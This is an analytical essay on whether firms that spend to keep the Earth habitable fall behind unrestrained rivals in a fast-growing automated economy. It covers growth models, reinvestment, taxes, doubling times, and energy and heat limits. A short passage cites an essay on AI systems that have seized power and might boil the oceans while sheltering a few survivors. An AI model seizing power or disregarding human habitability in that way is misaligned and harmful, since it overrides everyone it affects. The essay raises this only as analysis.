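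Binder tested how growth would change if mines needed more capital per tonne because the ore was poorer, and stricter environmental standards could have a similar effect. Doubling the capital needed for all metals and other non-fuel minerals lowers growth by about 0.018 a year, or 2.3%. Mining is a small part of the economy, so even expensive standards there would slow growth very little. The same increase for oil and gas would lower growth by 7%.

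Environmental checks could be more expensive because they take time. Suppose equipment takes about five weeks to enter service. Binder's economy then grows at 0.66 a year if buildings take six months, and at 0.59 if they take a year. A restrained firm whose finished factories stood idle for six months while inspectors tested the local water would therefore bear a penalty of 11%. Checks done before anyone had made the steel and concrete would cost much less, because little capital would sit idle. In the third part of the series, Binder assumes that AI will eliminate regulatory delay. A firm that kept its environmental reviews would have to do them very quickly to match that assumption.

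Leaving land alone barely slows growth at first. Restrained firms that kept half of their land free of solar panels and factories could keep doubling until the other half was full. They would then have to stop one doubling early, and their odds would halve while their rivals filled the remaining land. A rule about which land to spare could slow them sooner. For Binder's short-lived solar system with storage, moving the panels from next to the factories to 1,000 km away lowers the maximum growth rate of the energy supply from 25 a year to 16. That 36% reduction would affect the whole economy only if energy were its bottleneck.

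Waste heat limits how much energy machines can use on Earth, even if the energy is clean, because almost all of it ends up as heat. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, describes this as the hardest physical limit on Earth to engineer around. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power. At 1,000 terawatts, fewer than six doublings away, the heat would average about 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

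How much a firm heats the Earth depends partly on its energy source. Nuclear plants release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, and add heat only where they are darker than what they cover. Nuclear power is slightly faster than solar with batteries in Binder's table, but restrained firms that chose it would reach the heat limit sooner and then have to stop expanding on Earth or move to space.

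### Why the cost could be tiny in the long run

The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses this fact to argue that moving industry into space could raise output about a billionfold, if raw materials did not run short first. An economy that used most of the Sun's energy would give up only about half a billionth of it by leaving the Earth's share alone. This would be a one-off loss, so it would not slow growth year after year as a less productive power plant does.

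Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that preserving the Earth from the environmental damage of industrial expansion would probably take less than a billionth of all resources. The essay concerns AI systems that have seized power, but the arithmetic is the same for firms. It also points out that protecting the Earth takes more resources than keeping people alive. An AI that cared very slightly about humans might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Estimates of the resources needed to support humans can therefore be far below what is needed to keep the planet habitable.

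The argument applies only once industry has reached space on a large scale. Until then, the Earth's land, fuel and capacity to shed heat make up most of the resources firms have, and sparing them can reduce growth by a large fraction.

### The dispute over the early years

Critch accepts the long-run point but argues that the early advantage of ignoring human values would not be tiny. Christiano asked where such an advantage would come from and suggested some possibilities, including that a hospitable environment might become very expensive relative to the size of the economy. He could think of many versions of that idea but found none plausible.

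Binder's figures give a plausible estimate of what it costs to keep the Earth habitable. In Binder's model, growing 43% more slowly has about the same effect as giving away 43% of the output a firm could have reinvested. If restrained firms used solar and batteries while their rivals used cheap fossil fuels, the restrained firms' odds would halve by the time their rivals had grown fivefold. In Christiano's savings example, the same halving takes ten-thousandfold growth. Even if the restrained firms used nuclear power and their rivals relied on depleted fossil fuels, the odds would halve by the time the rivals had grown about 150-fold.

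This supports Critch's conclusion about the early years more than Critch's reasons for it. In reply to Christiano, Critch expected the main cost to come from failures to coordinate, and did not argue that clean air or a stable climate would be expensive. Critch described a culture that gains ground through faster and more automated business practices. Each advantage would be too small to alarm regulators, but the advantages would add up. The penalty for using clean energy is much larger and easier to see. A government could measure it and remove most of it by taxing or banning fossil fuels for everyone.

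Christiano makes the better case about how long the penalty would last. He also expected the period of rapid growth, when people would need protection, to be short. Cheap oil might last for only two doublings of the world economy, and better solar power could eliminate or reverse the penalty. The danger is that firms burn coal through many more doublings, or that a lean fossil-fuelled economy grows faster than solar power improves, as in Binder's comparison of 1.15 with 0.48.

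A temporary penalty could have permanent effects. Forethought argues that countries could turn a passing economic lead into a lasting one by claiming the resources of the solar system, and the same could be true of firms. If everyone took a share of space in proportion to their size, restrained firms that had fallen to 35% of the economy would keep about 35%, and could then protect the Earth almost for free. Forethought leaves open whether the leader could instead take nearly everything, in which case a few years of cheap coal and gas might decide who controlled the solar system's resources.

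## How reinvestment turns a cost into slower growth

A firm that spends 1% of its output on clean air and water might lose a tenth of its growth, a hundredth of it, or none. The loss depends on where the firm finds the money and how much of its output it already needs to replace worn-out machines. Binder's penalties for clean energy apply to economies that reinvest everything, whereas people today consume most of what firms produce.

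### The growth model

In the simplest growth model, output is proportional to capital. Let A be the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, s the fraction of output that a firm puts into new capital (including replacements), and d the fraction of its capital that wears out each year. Then

growth rate = sA − d

A firm with 300 units of capital and an A of 1/3 produces 100 units a year. If s is 25%, it buys 25 units' worth of machines. If d is 5%, it loses 15 units to wear. Its capital therefore grows by 10 units, or 3.3%.

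These figures are close to today's. Christiano puts the global saving rate at 25%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives the US capital stock in 2019 as about $70 trillion. US output that year was a little over $20 trillion, so A was about 0.3.

Today's economy does not really follow the model, because extra machines are less useful without extra workers to run them. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that lower saving reduces the growth rate in an economy that grows by accumulating capital, but not in one that grows mainly through labour-saving technology. The model fits a machine economy better. *Explosive growth from AI automation* treats digital workers as a second kind of capital, which firms build from their output and which also wears out. Doubling both kinds of capital doubles output, so growth can continue as long as firms keep reinvesting and do not run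 out of anything else.

### Where the money comes from

Suppose that a restrained firm spends a fraction c of its output on habitability, and that an unrestrained rival is identical in every other way. If the restrained firm takes the whole cost out of reinvestment, its reinvestment rate falls from s to s − c. The growth gap is then cA, and the growth penalty is

p = cA / (sA − d)

If the firm cuts its dividends instead, its owners have less to spend, but it buys as many machines as before, so the gap is zero and the firm keeps its share of the economy. If it cuts dividends and reinvestment by the same proportion, it reinvests the usual fraction s of the remaining 1 − c of its output, so the gap is csA.

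A 1% cost is one unit for the firm that produces 100 units. If the whole unit comes out of reinvestment, the firm grows by 9 units instead of 10, a penalty of 10%. If the cost is spread evenly, a quarter of a unit comes out of reinvestment, and the penalty is 2.5%.

A machine economy might produce one unit of output per unit of capital each year (an A of 1) and lose 10% of its capital to wear. If it reinvests everything, 100 units of capital produce 100 units of output, of which 10 replace old machines and 90 are growth. It pays no dividends that could be cut instead, so spending one unit on habitability reduces growth from 90 units to 89, a penalty of about 1.1%.

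### Why thin growth magnifies a small cost

A firm has to replace what wears out before it can grow. In the example with today's figures, replacement uses 15 of the 25 units the firm invests. The environmental cost comes out of the remaining 10, so a cost of 1% of output cuts growth by 10%. If the firm invested only 16 units, it would have one left for growth, and the same cost would stop it from growing at all.

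| Case, with c = 1% | A | s | d | Growth rate per year | Penalty if the cost comes out of reinvestment | Penalty if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy like today's | 1/3 | 25% | 5% | 0.033 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Firm that barely grows | 1/3 | 16% | 5% | 0.003 | 100% | 16% |
| Machine economy, reinvests everything | 1 | 100% | 10% | 0.90 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Machine economy, reinvests half | 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
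| The same with fast-wearing machines | 1 | 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Fast-wearing machines, low output, reinvests everything | 1/3 | 100% | 30% | 0.033 | 10% | 10% |

The rows with 30% wear use an estimate for the graphics processors that run AI, which Trammell contrasts with the old rule of thumb that capital loses 5% to 10% of its value a year. In the last row, the firm reinvests all its output and still has a penalty of 10%, because replacement uses up nine-tenths of what it produces. Full reinvestment therefore keeps the penalty close to c only if machines produce much more in a year than they lose to wear.

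Some of that 30% may be obsolescence rather than physical wear. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that obsolescence accounts for much of measured depreciation and would disappear if technology stood still. For example, a firm will probably have to replace five-year-old chips that still work if its rivals have much better ones.

A large penalty doesn't always mean that a firm loses share quickly in years. When the cost comes out of reinvestment, the growth gap is cA, which doesn't depend on s or d. The barely growing firm and the economy like today's both lose a third of a percentage point of growth a year, so against otherwise identical rivals their odds both halve in about 208 years. In the machine economy that reinvests everything, the penalty is a ninth of today's, but the gap is one percentage point, so the odds halve in about 69 years. Slow growth increases the loss of share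 per doubling, but the loss per year depends on how productive the machines are.

A firm that is barely growing will also shrink, whatever its rivals do, if its investment stops covering wear. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines a related threshold for whole economies, the point at which machines and artificial workers generate enough saving to pay for maintaining and advancing automation. An environmental cost of 1% or 2% of output could determine whether a machine economy near such a threshold can finance its own expansion, but it would hardly matter to one far above it.

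### Christiano's savings example

In Christiano's example of slow displacement, a person who saves 95% while the average saver saves 99% loses about half their share during ten-thousandfold growth. Whether that estimate is right depends on what the 95% and 99% are percentages of.

The most natural reading is that people save a fraction of their income and their wealth grows in proportion to what they save. The person's growth rate is then 95/99 of the average. When the economy grows by a factor of G, the person's share is multiplied by G^(−4/99). If the economy grows ten-thousandfold, the share falls by 31%. It halves only when the economy has grown by a factor of 2^(99/4), about 28 million.

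On another reading, people save a share of their wealth. Everyone's wealth earns the same return each period, after which the person keeps 95% of the total and the average saver keeps 99%. The person's share of all wealth therefore falls to 95/99 of its previous value each period and halves in about 17 periods. Christiano's figure is correct if the economy grows by about 73% a period, because it then grows ten-thousandfold in those 17 periods. If the economy grew by only 10% a period, ten-thousandfold growth would take 97 periods and the person would lose 98% of the original share. If it grew tenfold each period, the same growth would take four periods and the person would lose 15%.

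The figure also applies to saving out of income if income means output before wear and wear uses up about 46% of it. The average saver then has 53% of output left for growth and the person has 49%, so the person's penalty is about 7.5% instead of 4%.

If saving is a share of income after wear, Christiano's conclusion is safer than it looks from the example. But if saving is a share of wealth, "very, very slowly" is true only when each period brings a lot of growth. Saying that a firm spends 1% on the environment is ambiguous in the same way. If its capital produces a third of its own value each year, 1% of capital is 3% of output. If it spends 60% of its revenue on parts and materials from other firms, 1% of revenue is 2.5% of the value it adds. The restraint cost c is a share of output. Economists leave out what firms buy from each other when they measure a whole economy's output, so a figure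 from a company's accounts usually needs converting before it can be used as c.

### Competition between savers

Differences in saving can be far larger than the four points in Christiano's example. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes two countries that start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year, but one saves everything and the other saves half. After two years, Binder says, the first produces twice as much as the second. The ratio is about 2.2 if the second country grows at half the rate of the first.

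A 1% restraint cost that comes out of reinvestment would take about a century to open the same gap, because the difference in reinvestment is one-fiftieth as large. An unrestrained firm that pays its owners 2% of its output will grow more slowly than a restrained firm that spends 1% on habitability and pays its owners nothing. How much firms pay out could therefore easily affect their growth more than whether they protect the environment, at least when protection is cheap.

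In Binder's example, the two countries together save 75% of their output at first. Two years later they save nearly 85%, although neither has changed its policy, because the country that saves everything now produces more of their combined output. Binder argues that when returns are this high, firms competing for market share and countries competing for power can outgrow less aggressive investors within a few years, which gives the low savers a reason to save more.

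This would be less of a problem today. Trammell explains that when the rich accumulate capital now, each additional machine earns less and workers' wages rise, which limits the concentration of income. Once machines can do all the work, this correction stops, and anyone who persistently saves more than others, for whatever reason, keeps getting richer relative to them.

Christiano raised the possibility that investment must approach 100%, because those who invest less lose ground, and Critch accepted it. But Christiano pointed out that competition can make everyone save without determining what they eventually do with the proceeds. Critch replied that an economy of machines that only invest is incompatible with human existence, and that those whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to win. Christiano later asked why people who want power for its own sake should outgrow people who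 care about human flourishing but invest just as much to have more influence later.

*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) discusses the general version of Christiano's question, the "strategy-stealing assumption" that people with good values can copy whatever their most ruthless competitors do and use the resources they gain differently at the end. One counterexample in the talk is agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and no one who wanted to use the galaxy would copy them. Another is that good values may require protecting fragile biological humans, whom competitors with other aims can neglect.

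The second counterexample applies to habitability. A restrained firm gains a great deal by postponing the environmental spending that can wait. If its output doubles every year, a restoration project that would cost 1% of its output now will cost about 0.001% in ten years, provided the project gets no more expensive. But the firm cannot postpone keeping the air breathable, and it cannot count on bringing back extinct species. Christiano's patient investors could match their rivals' saving on everything else, but they would still have to pay for these protections as they went along.

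### What owners spend

Rivals that reinvest everything are the worst case for restrained firms. Real owners presumably want to spend some of their money, which would slow their firms' growth.

Economists usually model this choice with two numbers. One is the owners' impatience, ρ, the yearly rate at which they discount the future. The other, η, describes how quickly additional spending loses its value to them as they get richer. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economy with output proportional to capital eventually grows at

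(A − ρ − d)/η

With an A of 1, wear of 10% and impatience of 2% a year, this gives growth of 0.88 when η is 1 and 0.44 when η is 2. Owners reinvest 98% of output in the first case and 54% in the second. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, according to Binder's review, so either reinvestment rate is possible.

The formula also shows where owners would find the money for habitability. If they treat the cost as a fall in A from 1 to 0.99 and plan again, their growth falls by 0.01/η. All of the cost comes out of reinvestment when η is 1, but only half does when η is 2, and the rest comes out of consumption. The penalty is about 1.1% of growth in both cases, because owners with an η of 2 cut reinvestment by less but were growing more slowly to begin with. These owners are not trying to hold their share of the economy, and owners who were could pay the whole cost out of consumption instead.

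In Binder's most complete version of the model, which allows for costlier mining and construction delays, owners' spending lowers growth by 46%, from 0.59 a year to 0.32. This is slightly more than the 43% reduction from running an economy on solar power and batteries instead of cheap fossil fuels. A solar-powered firm that reinvested everything could therefore roughly keep up with a fossil-fuelled firm whose owners spent at that rate. Binder warns that the figure describes a single planner in an isolated economy, and that competition could push saving well above the level in the model. Political instability could lower saving, since people who expect to lose their wealth have less reason to save it.

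In the machine economy with 10% wear, raising every firm's reinvestment rate from 50% to 100% lowers the restrained firms' penalty on a 1% cost from 2.5% to 1.1%, if the cost comes out of reinvestment. But it also eliminates the dividends, out of which those firms could have paid the cost with no penalty.

### Taxes on high savers

Christiano's other reason for doubting that high savers would take over is that taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than the difference in his example. In the growth model, a small tax would protect restrained firms. If A is 1 and c is 1%, they grow one percentage point a year more slowly than unrestrained firms, and an annual tax of 1% on the unrestrained firms' capital would close the gap.

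An ordinary tax would not do this. If a government took 20% of every firm's output, growth in the machine economy would fall from 0.90 to 0.70 a year. The gap would stay at one percentage point, so the penalty would rise from 1.1% to 1.4%. The revenue would help restrained firms only if some of it reached them, for instance as payment for their environmental work or as investment from people who received it.

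A consumption tax could be worse. Trammell notes that in an economy where output is proportional to capital, a flat consumption tax causes no inefficiency because it doesn't discourage saving. But he also notes that capital would still end up completely concentrated. An unrestrained firm that reinvested everything would pay nothing, while a restrained firm might have to pay tax on its environmental spending if the authorities counted that as consumption. Trammell recommends a progressive tax on capital, which limits concentration better but slows growth.

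Owners can also respond to a tax by investing elsewhere. Christiano expected low-tax countries to gain on the others even more slowly than high savers do. That may be true of countries that grow only out of their own savings, but capital shifts much faster in an example from Trammell. An investor holds equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing capital in place and puts all new investment into the other country. With returns of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital after about a decade. With returns of 100%, this takes less than a year. Trammell concludes that taxing capital would require strong international coordination, and expects this to get harder, since the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the countries trying to put pressure on it.

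Trammell also considers a minimum spending rate, like the rule that American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year. At machine-economy returns, 5% would constrain almost no firms, so the minimum would have to be much higher. Such a rule could help restrained firms. If every firm had to spend or pay out a tenth of its output, and environmental work counted towards that tenth, a firm with a restraint cost of 1% would pay its owners that much less and still grow as fast as its rivals. But firms would try to relabel investment as spending, and Trammell gives research and development as an example.

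### Firms that pay out their profits

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) argues that maximizing profit can hurt a firm's chances of survival, because profit-maximizing firms pay out too much. This is nearly the opposite of economists' long-standing argument that competition eliminates firms that do not maximize profit.

In the model, a firm's earnings vary randomly. The owner decides how much to take out and how much to keep, and the firm fails when its capital runs out. Profit means the money that investors and the owner receive, with later payments discounted. Each additional unit of capital adds less to earnings than the one before, so the policy that maximizes profit is to pay out nothing below a certain level of capital and everything above it. That level is therefore a ceiling on the firm's capital. Each time the firm is at the ceiling,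 there is some chance that a run of losses will ruin it before it gets back there, so the firm eventually fails.

A firm that keeps more of its earnings can escape. If it earns m a year on average and pays out a constant w, which is less than m, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/σ²)

where y is its starting capital and σ² the variance of its yearly earnings. Take a firm with capital of 100 and average earnings of 10, with a standard deviation of 30. If it pays out 5 a year, it has a 67% chance of never failing. If it also spends 1 a year on habitability, the chance falls to 59%. If it takes that 1 out of the payments to its owners, the chance stays at 67%, just as a cost paid out of dividends leaves growth unchanged in the simpler model.

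Firms like this can find investors without maximizing profit, as long as the most productive firms are scarce enough to earn more than investors require. Dutta and Radner conclude that after a long time practically all surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profit.

This supports the expectation that competition favours firms that retain their earnings, but less strongly than it first appears to. In the model, survival does not require reinvesting everything, because any constant payout below average earnings gives a firm some chance of lasting forever. The model also assumes diminishing returns to capital, whereas machine economies grow quickly because returns do not diminish. Dutta and Radner note that without diminishing returns, the maximum profit is either zero or infinite. If returns are higher than the rate at which investors discount the future, an owner can always gain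 by waiting another year to withdraw the money. A profit-maximizing firm would then reinvest everything, so there would be no ceiling on its capital to keep it at risk of ruin.

Takeovers and copying could also change the result. Shareholders might replace a manager who hoarded money, unless a takeover battle cost too much. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would have no reason to fund a firm that maximized anything other than profit. Dutta and Radner found that even a short delay in copying preserves their result. A delay was a safe assumption in 1999 but is less safe for a firm that is mostly software, although its competitors would still have to build the factories.

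The result is also about the number of firms, not their wealth. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim only to survive eventually make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. A machine economy could similarly contain many restrained firms that are in no danger of failing but together own very little.

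## Choosing a doubling time and counting the doublings left

The unrestrained firms' doubling time, T, determines how many years the restrained firms take to lose a given share. No machine economy exists yet, so researchers can't measure T. They instead estimate how long today's factories would take to build a second set of factories if robots did all the work.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

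Imagine an economy of ten machines. Each machine can make four tonnes of steel a year or build two new machines a year, and each new machine takes two tonnes of steel. If five machines make steel and five build machines, the economy makes 20 tonnes of steel and turns it into ten new machines a year. If one machine in ten wears out each year, the number of machines grows at a rate of 0.9 a year and doubles in about nine months. But if nine machines make steel and one builds machines, the economy builds only two machines a year and leaves 32 tonnes of steel unused.

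In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries. It combines the 2017 tables of their purchases from each other with tables of their equipment and buildings and how fast these wear out. Binder added roads, water systems and public power utilities, which private firms use but do not own. If x is the list of every industry's yearly output, then

x = Mx + Wx + gKx

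Here Mx is what the industries use up in production, Wx is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and Kx is the capital they hold. To grow at rate g, they must add gKx of new capital each year. Households consume nothing. John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest g that any mix of industries can sustain. With one industry and no materials used up, the equation reduces to the growth model sA − d with a reinvestment rate of 100%.

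The fastest-growing mix looks very different from today's economy. Construction makes up 19.5% of output instead of 4.7%, and machinery 17.1% instead of 1.1%. Binder calculated the growth rate of this mix and then added one cost at a time:

| Costs included so far | Growth rate, plants staffed day and night | Doubling time | Growth rate, plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and wear, with free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 |
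| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 |
| Mining that needs twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 |
| Owners' spending | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 |

Robots lower the growth rate only slightly because they are cheap compared with the work they replace. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, but it replaces more than a hundred workers and pays for itself in about a week. The server figure depends on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls to 0.46.

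Mining gets harder because miners take the best deposits first. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining roughly as much again as in all of history, with about 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) doubles the capital needed for all mining and intends this to cover the switch away from fossil fuels too. That looks optimistic, since Binder's economies that run on nuclear power or on solar with batteries grew much more slowly than 0.70 a year, even without delays. The paper's doubling time on clean energy is closer to two years than one.

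Delays matter because capital earns nothing while a factory is unfinished. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple formula for an economy that reinvests everything and has no wear. If output per unit of capital is A and each new machine starts work L years after the firm pays for it, then

g = A e^(−gL)

A six-month delay lowers growth from 1 to 0.70 when A is 1, and from 10 to 2.65 when A is 10. Better machines therefore speed up a fast-growing economy much less than a slow one, unless firms also build faster.

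The results do not depend much on using American data. Assuming free labour and present working hours, a coarser method gives a rate of 0.54 for the United States and rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France across other rich countries. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable.

### The slower start and the faster finish

Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories to grow at these rates immediately. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest path from the present mix to the fastest-growing one, without letting anyone's consumption fall. Energy is the slowest important industry to expand. If firms reinvest half of all output and new capital takes six months to enter service, energy output takes 4.3 years to double, then 2.3 years to double again. Tearing down houses and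 offices for parts would save a few months at most.

Later doublings could take less than a year even with existing technology. In the third part, Binder lets firms choose methods that suit cheap robots and scarce capital. They drop offices, manage every plant about as well as the best ones, and build machines that wear out sooner but cost less. They also revive old methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery. That trade is worthwhile once robots are cheap. With these changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months. One reader, an engineer, suggested also making everything five times smaller, because small machines finish their work sooner, and estimated a doubling time of about five weeks.

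### Other estimates and today's robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar starting figure with two simpler estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The first notes that American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to a year or less because AI could run the factories better. The second assumes that a $100,000 humanoid robot does the work of six people earning $40,000 each, so it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker can use existing factories. Including the cost of new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineers lower it to about one. However, in the appendix that contains both estimates, they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

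Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to fall to weeks or days as robots improve. They base this partly on biology. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so self-copying machines with brains are possible at those speeds. Robots, however, would also need chip factories, which neither animal has to build. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson extrapolates from history. The human population doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every thousand years after it, and the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. A similar jump would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. This estimate relies on very few past jumps and doesn't identify which machines would produce the growth.

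Real robot production grows at very different speeds. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, give these figures:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

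The figure for humanoid robots is closest to the forecasts but is the least reliable, because buyers want most of these robots for research or publicity. Robotic arms already do a lot of factory work, and their output takes eight years to double. None of these figures measures how fast robots can copy themselves, since people and ordinary factories still make the robots.

Figures from real factories help with estimating the doubling time in the early years. A Chinese robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build, and a Western one usually takes two years or more. The world makes enough precision gears for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly five doublings above 2025 humanoid output. Sudden demand can make output grow much faster. In the Second World War, growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold a year, a doubling time of eight months. Denain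 and Rivière think that if demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, factories could be making five to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

### Reasons to expect much slower growth

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) casts doubt on whether the economy could ever sustain growth of 30% a year. Its most important objection is that explosive growth requires output to rise in proportion to capital. If each 1% of extra capital added only 0.9% to output, ten doublings of capital would halve output per unit of capital. The growth rate of an economy with an A of 1 and wear of 10% would then fall from 0.90 to 0.40. Binder's tables can't rule this out, because they describe an economy of one size. Binder would reply that machines run into diminishing returns today mainly for lack of workers, and that mining is too small a part of the economy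 to replace labour as the bottleneck. That reply is convincing for the first few doublings but much less so for the tenth.

The essay also notes that new ideas are getting harder to find, with American research productivity halving every 13 years. That weakens the case for doubling times of days or weeks, but not the case for one year, which assumes no new technology. Another objection is that somebody has to buy the output. If owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outgrow consumption and profits would collapse. This could well restrain investors who want to sell to people, but it would not restrain an owner who wanted factories for military power, or firms that sell mainly to each other, as in Critch's Production Web.

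Tasks that only people can do might also limit growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. Twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings, so the reply depends on machines learning the remaining tasks by then. Trammell and Korinek agree that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all of production, including making more machines, so much of the dispute is about whether automation will be complete.

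Chips could be a bottleneck even then. Readers of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, an earlier version of Binder's first part, suggested that chip production might expand too slowly. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, but admitted to not having investigated the question in detail.

Even if the Earth can absorb only so much energy, an economy could still double every year for several years before reaching that limit. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that the limit prevents AI from causing explosive growth at all, because more efficient machines lead people to use more energy in total, but the limit applies to total energy use and not to the speed of growth.

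A reasonable doubling time T for a fully automated economy with roughly present technology is one to two years, after a first doubling of about four years. A T of weeks requires machines that nobody has built. If automation stays incomplete, T could remain at 15 to 30 years.

### Why the number of doublings matters more

This wide range of doubling times affects the restrained firms' final share much less than their share in a given year, because N doublings multiply their odds by 2^(−pN) however long each doubling takes. With a growth penalty of 10%, six doublings reduce their share from 50% to 40%. That takes 180 years if the unrestrained firms double every 30 years, six years if they double every year, and twelve weeks if they double every two weeks.

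T still matters to anyone who wants to intervene, since a parliament can do far more in 180 years than in twelve weeks. T can also change the penalty. Suppose that environmental checks lengthen the delay before new machines start work from three months to six. In Binder's simple formula, with an A of 1, this lowers growth from 0.82 to 0.70, a penalty of 14%. With an A of 10, growth falls from 3.83 to 2.65, a penalty of 31%. For each doubling, the same added delay takes more than twice as large a fraction of the faster firm's growth. A cost that takes a fixed fraction of output causes about the same penalty at any speed, if the economy reinvests everything and has little wear.

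### Counting the doublings

Doublings are simplest to count in energy, because every machine needs it and physics limits the supply. Binder puts the world's energy use at 18 terawatts, while counts of all fuel and electricity come to about 20, a difference of only a seventh of a doubling. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, which reflects about 30% and absorbs the other 122,000. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ terawatts.

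| Limit | Power in terawatts | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Doublings from 0.1 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1,200 | 6 | 14 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 8 | 16 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 122,000 | 13 | 20 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 44 | 52 |

The last column is for an AI industry that starts out using 0.1 terawatts, as much as a hundred one-gigawatt data centres. It can double nearly eight times before it uses as much energy as the whole world does now. The starting point hardly matters, since an industry half that size would have only one extra doubling left, or nearly nine in total.

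Forethought counts about 30 doublings for humanoid robots, from fewer than 100,000 to 100 trillion. The limit is 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 10,000 terawatts, which is only nine doublings above present world energy use. At a human body's 100 watts each, 100,000 robots would use about ten megawatts, and the other 21 doublings would bring that up to present world energy use. This count works for robots but not for the economy's capital, because the mines, power plants and factories behind the robots already exist and cannot double nearly as many times.

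If machines became more efficient, firms could double their capital more times than they double their energy use. If each doubling of capital needed only 1.5 times the energy, six doublings of energy would allow about ten of capital. Heavy industry has little room to become more efficient. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the energy that chemistry requires, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Computing has far more room, since chips give off many times the minimum heat that physics requires.

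Materials could stop growth sooner. Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings from now, and tin would run short near 1,000 terawatts. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and engineers could probably design panels without caesium. Copper is harder to avoid. Covering all land with the system would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than three times identified resources, though aluminium can replace much of it.

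### How much heat the Earth can take

If most of the energy came from fossil or nuclear fuel, waste heat would harm people well before machines reached some of the limits in the table. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, but it has no fixed maximum rate, because a warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The harm therefore depends on how warm the planet must get to shed the extra heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, say instead that the planet already sheds heat at close to its maximum capacity, and they warn of a sudden ecological collapse if AI adds much more. They give no figure for how much is too much.

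A 1% increase in the heat the Earth must shed raises its radiating temperature by 0.25%, or about 0.6°C. Melting ice and extra water vapour would amplify this to roughly 2°C at the surface, on top of warming from greenhouse gases. That would be very damaging, but people could survive it. Three doublings later, at about 10,000 terawatts, the added heat would be 20 watts per square metre, as much as from five doublings of the carbon dioxide in the air. Large parts of the Earth would then be too hot for people. With nuclear or fossil power, an economy that starts at 20 terawatts therefore has about six doublings before heat becomes a very serious problem, and no more than nine before it becomes a catastrophe.

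Solar power avoids most of the heat but needs surface area. By the eighth doubling, panels would cover all land, including farms and forests. Capturing all the sunlight the Earth absorbs would mean covering the oceans too, so the thirteenth doubling is impossible on a habitable planet.

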